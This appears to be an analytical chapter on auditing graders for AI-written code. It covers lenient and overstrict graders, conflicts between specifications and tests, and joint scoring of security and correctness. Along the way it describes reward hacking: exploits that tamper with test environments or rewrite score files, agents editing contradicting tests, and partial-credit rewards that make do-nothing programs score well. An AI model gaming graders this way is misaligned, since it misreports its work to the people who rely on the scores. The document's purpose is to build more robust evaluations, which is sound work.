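Ray also tried some graders that people already use. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right value somewhere in the text without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on whether the task requires a marked answer. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but it had failed to read any of them, and the set contained no correct requests for comparison. The audit begins with a correct program because a grader that can't read its input rejects every useless one.

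### Graders that reject correct programs

Running a correct program often exposes more grader faults than running useless ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders for a benchmark of software that agents restore to working order. In 24 cases the grader rejected good work, and in only two did it accept bad work. The benchmark's developers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the defects. They found some of them because several separately written programs agreed with each other but not with the expected answer. That signal is useful when nobody has a trusted solution to submit.

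Graders written by models also tend to reject correct solutions. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the graders that *Veritas* wrote rejected the do-nothing submission 97% of the time but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks from specifications for 291 tasks. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that required more than the specification did.

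In the worst case, the tests contradict the task. Suppose the description of `total` requires an error for an unreadable line, but a test expects 127 for (120, x5, 7). The correct program, V2, fails this test, and V4, which counts the unreadable line as 0, passes. An agent trying to pass has a reason to write V4 or edit the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for such conflicts before an agent starts work. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. The aim is to prove that

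¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

which means that no program *f* satisfies both the specification and the tests. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But the proof is about the translations, and a person still has to judge whether they match the originals. When the researchers read 60 proofs, they judged 52 to be faithful.

*SpecGuard* was tested on SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the descriptions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved a conflict in 51.1% of the altered tasks. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for a language model that judged each task directly. Much of the difference arises because *SpecGuard* can decline to give a verdict, which it did in 34.9% of cases and the judging model never did. On unaltered tasks, *SpecGuard* raised more false alarms than the judging model, 6.0% compared with 2.3%. The highest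 detection rate, 72.8%, came from Claude Fable 5 and includes conflicts found by running the specification without a proof.

Artificial conflicts may be easier to find than natural ones. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, *SpecGuard* identified nine and proved eight of those. Its "no conflict" verdict also does not prove that a correct program could pass, so where a trusted solution exists, running it is still the simpler check.

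### Lenient graders that pass the audit

A grader that rejects every useless program it is tested on checks at least something about the task, but it may still accept other wrong programs, however many it rejects. If even one useless program passes, the grader is unsound in the terms of Barr and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap by running two kinds of submission on the official graders of existing benchmarks. One kind did nothing, and the other was a correct solution with a part removed or altered.

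| Benchmark | Tasks | Do-nothing submission | Nearly correct submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | 146 | Passes the database comparison on 24 | Passes on another 33 that reject the do-nothing one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | Fails on all | A defective one passes on 6 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | Fails on all | A defective one passes on 3 |

An audit with do-nothing programs would find no problems in the last two benchmarks, yet defective work passes on nine of the 72 tasks. Researchers tested DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks, by removing one block of changes at a time from the correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks.

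Testing a grader with nearly correct programs is a stricter audit than testing it with useless ones, but it takes more work because many of the accepted programs turn out to be correct. The tests for Terminal-Bench accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, and the researchers found on reading them that 34 still met every requirement. For TB-Science, 41 of the 46 accepted solutions did. Doing nothing is rarely the right answer to a programming task, so when a grader accepts a program that does nothing, the result needs less checking.

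A useless program can also do a lot of work. Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, includes a task that processes a company's transactions. Its grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Testing the grader with an empty output would not reveal this flaw, because the totals would not match. A wrapper that swallows errors would not reveal it either if the data caused no errors. Only someone who had thought about what the transactions were for would try the "unknown customer" program.

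The programs in the audit also don't tamper with the grader, but a model in training might. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task. It worked because the graders ran their tests in an environment that the submission could modify. In one of Zeng and colleagues' attacks, a background process rewrote the file that held the score. Blocking this attack requires running the submission without write access to that file, then testing the restriction with a program that tries to write to it.

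## Combining the checks into one grade

Every check described so far catches some wrong programs and misses others, so a grader usually runs several and combines their results into a single pass/fail verdict or score. The arithmetic is much the same whether the grader checks outputs with tests, a reference program or postconditions, so the examples here use tests.

### Why both kinds of check need the same program

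Evaluations of AI-written code have often measured safety on one set of tasks and correctness on another. According to Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, this is because most sets of security tasks lack unit tests, while the usual correctness benchmarks are so simple that nearly every solution is secure.

Two separate scores don't show how many programs are both safe and correct. A model could write `Ok(0)` for every safety task and a program like V1, which aborts on bad input, for every correctness task. If the correctness tests contained only good input, the model would score 100% on both sets without writing one program that is both safe and correct.

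A grader has to run both checks on each program to find the share that passes both, because the two separate totals leave a wide range of possible values even on the same tasks. If a share *s* of programs passes the safety check and a share *f* passes the tests, the share that passes both lies between *s* + *f* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *f*. If 60% pass each check, between 20% and 60% pass both. In the *PatchBench* results, Codex scored 81.7% on security and 70.9% on semantics, so its joint score could have been anywhere from 52.6% to 70.9%. The measured joint score was 59.2%.

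Dai and colleagues did this for four techniques meant to make models write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on programs with and without vulnerabilities. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of words as it writes and adds security advice to the prompt. PromSec scans the finished code and keeps revising the prompt until the scanner finds nothing. The researchers ran unit tests and three scanners, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, on the same Python programs. Like lint tools, these scanners match patterns in the source code.

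This is what PromSec did to GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions to 1,140 tasks (the counts are calculated from the published shares):

| Result | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit finds no problem | 860 (0.75) | 965 (0.85) |
| Passes all its tests | 579 (0.51) | 361 (0.32) |
| Passes all its tests, and no scanner finds a problem | 367 (0.32) | 279 (0.24) |

Bandit's score rose, which is unsurprising because PromSec uses scanners such as Bandit to decide when to stop. Of the programs that still worked, 77% passed every scanner, up from 63%. But 218 fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and passed every scanner fell by 88. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks solved fell from 0.60 to 0.46 and the joint score from 0.38 to 0.36.

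CodeGuard+ raised the joint score for two models, CodeLlama and Mistral. But it had an advantage, because the researchers chose its security advice based on what the scanners had found in the same model's earlier code.

To find out why programs stopped working, the researchers looked at one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. It had written 146 programs that passed their tests but contained a problem that a scanner flagged. Each technique turned some of these into programs that were clean but broken:

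| Technique | Clean but broken, out of 146 | Share of these with the relevant code removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

One task was to create files containing random numbers. The original program did this but built a directory path from unchecked input. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import lines and the function's declaration, so the scanners had nothing to flag. PromSec also broke 70% of the model's programs that had been working and clean, so not all the damage came from removing vulnerabilities.

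The models in this study are old, so its rates tell us little about current models. Scanners also differ from the three generic checks because they guess from the text of the program, whereas an illegal memory access that a sanitizer reports really happened. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable, of which CodeQL caught two, Bandit three and Bearer nine.

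*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs on one benchmark failed a security test, but the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of them. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-examined SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec and found that 37% to 60% of the outputs labelled secure did not work. The reason for these results also applies to generic checks, because deleting code helps a program pass a sanitizer as well as a scanner.

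### Testing security instead of scanning for it

In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (August 2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues replaced the scanners with tests that attack the program. They count a program as secure if it passes every security test for its task. For two of their three benchmarks, they accepted a set of tests only if a secure solution passed it and a vulnerable but working version failed at least one security test. A do-nothing program may pass all the security tests because it never reaches the dangerous operation, so the main score also requires every functional test to pass.

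The study covers 31 Python tasks and five models (four versions of Qwen, plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash), with five runs per condition. The models could see some of the tests, but the final score came from hidden tests that used different kinds of input and attack.

Showing a model all the visible tests before it wrote any code raised the joint score by 19.3 percentage points on average. The score rose in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 22.2% to 73.3% on one benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on another.

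The researchers also tried showing the model the tests its program failed and letting it revise the program up to twice. Each comparison began from the same 465 programs, so any difference came from the revisions. When the model received the full logs of all failures, its revisions repaired 83 programs and spoiled three that had been both working and secure. When it received a short list of failures, with security failures at the top, its revisions repaired 80 and spoiled none.

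On one benchmark, eight working programs stopped working after the short-list feedback, but the joint score did not change. All eight had been insecure, so they scored 0 both before and after. Liang and colleagues found these failures only because they also counted the programs that were working and secure, working but insecure, secure but broken, and neither working nor secure.

Between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed a hidden test, depending on the method. The study used only 31 tasks, and no difference between methods was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is better evidence for how to grade than for which prompting method is best.

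### Two ways to score a program on both

Dai and colleagues report two joint scores. Suppose a model writes *k* programs for a task. For program *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if it passes the safety check and 0 if not, *p*ᵢ be the share of tests it passes, and *a*ᵢ be 1 if it passes every test and 0 if not.

Secure-Pass@*k* = (1/*k*) Σ *s*ᵢ *a*ᵢ

SAFE@*k* = (1/*k*) Σ *s*ᵢ (exp(*p*ᵢ) − 1) / (*e* − 1)

Secure-Pass, a metric from earlier work, counts a program only if it is safe and passes every test. Dai and colleagues found this too harsh, because a program that passes most of its tests may need only a few more lines and could save a developer time. SAFE therefore gives partial credit, on an exponential scale that keeps the credit low until the program passes most tests. A safe program that passes a tenth of its tests gets 0.06, one that passes half gets (1.649 − 1) / 1.718 = 0.38, and one that passes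 nine tenths gets 0.85.

The six versions of `total` show how the scores work. The tests are the four from earlier: two lists with different totals, one list with an unreadable line, and one list whose sum is too large. The generic checks replace the security check, and *k* is 1. The last column is a weighted grade, explained in the next part.

| Version | Generic checks | Tests passed | Secure-Pass | SAFE | Weighted grade |
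|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: aborts on an unreadable line | fails | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V2: correct | passes | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V3: returns 0 at once | passes | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| V4: counts an unreadable line as 0 | passes | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| V5: stops at an unreadable line | passes | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| V6: always returns an error | passes | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

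Only Secure-Pass separates V2 from everything else. V6 scores 0.38 on SAFE although it never reads its input, because the correct result for half of the tests is an error. V4 scores 0.65, so a model that solved no tasks but wrote a program like V4 for each one would score higher than a model that solved 60% of its tasks and returned `Ok(0)` for the rest.

### Partial credit for doing nothing

The weighted grade in the last column comes from a formula that looks reasonable:

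```python
def grade(program, tests):
    if can_panic(program):
        return 0.0
    passed = sum(program(t.input) == t.expected for t in tests)
    return 0.4 + 0.6 * passed / len(tests)
```

A program that can panic scores 0. Any other program scores 0.4 for being panic-free, plus 0.6 times the fraction of tests it passes. Suppose a task has ten tests, and one of them expects 0 for an empty list. A program that always returns `Ok(0)` passes only that test and scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

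If V2 used an ordinary `+` instead of `checked_add`, in a build that panics on overflow, it would still give the right total for every list of readable lines whose sum fits in 64 bits, and an error for every unreadable line. It would panic only on enormous sums. If a model checker found that case, the program would score 0, while the program that ignores its input scores 0.46.

Averages across tasks have the same problem. A model that submits `Ok(0)` for 100 tasks of this kind averages 0.46, slightly more than the 0.45 for a model that solves 45 of them perfectly and leaves a possible panic in the other 55.

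In training, the formula also discourages serious attempts at hard tasks. Suppose a model's serious attempt solves a task completely with probability *r* and otherwise panics. The attempt scores *r* on average, while a do-nothing program that passes a share *d* of the tests always scores 0.4 + 0.6*d*. If *d* = 0.1, a serious attempt scores higher on average only when *r* is above 46%. The model therefore scores higher by returning a constant on its hardest tasks, where practice would be most useful.

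*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used these weights to train a small model on programming puzzles, with a reward of 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a score from Bandit. Bandit found no issues in any of the evaluated programs, so every program received the full 0.4. For three of the four model versions compared, no program passed a single test, and the average reward was still 0.40.

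Their functional score raises the floor further. It gives 0.2 if the program parses, rising to 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something, and awards the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. `print(0)` therefore gets 0.6 for function even if it passes no test, and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 overall, so solving the puzzle adds only 0.24.

Sijwali and Saha used staged credit because a model that almost never passes all the tests almost always gets 0 from an all-or-nothing reward and learns nothing from it. In their earlier runs, DeepSeek-6.7B passed every test on 14.3% of the puzzles and StarCoder2-7B on 1.3%, and about a quarter of the failures produced no output, often because of a missing `print`. The version they trained longest passed at least one test on one of 20 puzzles, and the other versions passed no tests on any of them. A difference of one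 puzzle is too small to show that staged credit helps.

Partial credit is even riskier when a grader compares a program's outputs with a reference on thousands of random inputs. V6 matches the correct program on almost every random list, so its weighted grade would round to 1. Credit for the share of postconditions met has a similar weakness, because a program that returns a constant can meet weak contracts.

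### Possible repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to use Secure-Pass and give no partial credit. This suits a team that must accept or reject a change, since it shouldn't merge a program that passes only three-quarters of its tests. It is least suited to training, because most attempts at a hard task then score 0. It also requires every test to be right, because one faulty test fails every correct program. A program can also get worse while its score stays at 0, as with the eight programs in Liang and colleagues' study. Reporting the four groups alongside the score would show this, but the result would no longer be a single number.

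Multiplying the two results, as SAFE does, removes the 0.4 floor that adding them creates, and V3's grade falls to 0. A do-nothing program such as V6 still gets whatever score its constant output gets on the tests.

The grader can subtract *d*, the largest share of tests that any do-nothing program passes, which the audit in the previous section already measures. A safe program that passes a share *p* then scores (*p* − *d*) / (1 − *d*), or 0 if that is negative. For `total`, *d* is 0.5 because V6 passes half the tests, so V3 and V6 score 0, V4 and V5 score 0.5, and V2 scores 1. This method requires running the audit on every task, and it gives no credit for small but real progress below *d*, such as a program that sums short lists correctly but fails on errors.

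Another option is to score ordinary tests and must-fail tests separately and use the lower of the two pass rates as the grade. V6 passes no ordinary test and V3 passes no test of either kind, so both get 0 without an audit. V4 passes both ordinary tests and one of the two must-fail tests, so it gets 0.5. This method also works for the random lists if the grader scores readable and unreadable ones separately. But with only one or two must-fail tests, the score moves in large steps, and one faulty test can halve it.

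None of these repairs helps the nearly correct program that panics on enormous sums. The grader could cap such a program's score at 0.5 instead of giving it 0, which would put it above the do-nothing program once the floor is gone. But then a score above 0 would no longer mean that the program is panic-free. An attacker can also supply a rare input on purpose, so 0 may be the right grade for a program that handles input from strangers.

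The penalty also affects which repair a model learns. Under the weighted grade, the one-line change from V1 to V4 raises the score from 0 to 0.85, and reporting the error properly adds only another 0.15. Under Secure-Pass, V4 still scores 0 and only V2 gets credit. If training needs partial credit, V4 should at least get much less than V2.

### What generic checks add to tests

Generic checks cause a lot of trouble in these formulas, but a grader that uses tests alone can miss vulnerabilities. *DualGauge* (2025) explains that a secure program and a vulnerable one usually behave identically on normal inputs, so both pass a suite of ordinary tests. Generic checks need no expected outputs, so a grader can also run them on thousands of generated inputs.

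*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) measured how many wrong patches this catches. The study used 449 patches that GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR had produced for 45 bugs in C programs. All 449 passed the developers' tests, but 427 were wrong. The study's tool, Opad, used a fuzzer to generate up to 31,904 new inputs per bug and looked for crashes. It also ran the programs under Valgrind, which reports memory errors and leaks.

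Opad rejected 321 of the 427 wrong patches, or 75%, mostly because the patched program crashed on a fuzzed input. A single libtiff bug accounted for 248 of the wrong patches, and Opad rejected all of them. It rejected 73 of the other 179, or 41%.

In another libtiff bug, the program called a repair routine on some images that did not need it. SPR's wrong patches added `&& 0` to the condition, so the program never called the routine. The tests passed, but on a damaged image the program used a leftover value as an array index and crashed. Opad rejected 13 wrong patches for this bug, and SPR then found the correct one.

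Opad rejects a patch only for failures on inputs that the unpatched program handled without failing, because the program may contain other bugs that the patch was never meant to fix. If it had also counted failures that the old version shared, it would have rejected correct patches for 53% of the bugs. This rule is another way to handle the rare panic, but it works only where an earlier version exists, and it ignores any panic that version already had.

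Even so, Opad rejected three correct patches. In one case, the old program stopped before it reached an obsolete assertion, but the correct patch let it run on, and the assertion failed. The libtiff developers fixed the assertion after the researchers reported it.

Gao and colleagues improved the search for such inputs in their tool Fix2Fit. Fix2Fit favours inputs that reach new code. It also favours inputs on which the candidate patches behave differently, because one patch may crash where another does not. It runs the patches with sanitizers as well.

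They ran it for 24 hours on each of 81 bugs from six C projects. It discarded between 28% and 95% of the test-passing patches, depending on the project, and 61% for FFmpeg. They then ran the surviving patches on inputs that two other fuzzers had found, and 96.3% did not crash. With the standard fuzzer AFL, 85.4% of the survivors passed the same kind of cross-check.

Neither tool had expected outputs for the new inputs. For nine of Opad's 45 bugs, the fuzzer had already produced inputs that exercised the faulty behaviour. Gao and colleagues estimated that expected outputs for five to ten well-chosen inputs would raise the share of patches discarded to 93%. The estimate assumes that each expected output leaves only one group of similarly behaving patches, and that every group is equally likely to be the right one.

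Recent training data has the same kind of gap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) re-ran 873 attempts from the set used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the issue describes. Adding a sanitizer would not be enough to catch such patches, because they need not crash. Adding tests also requires care, because 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close such gaps failed on the correct patch.
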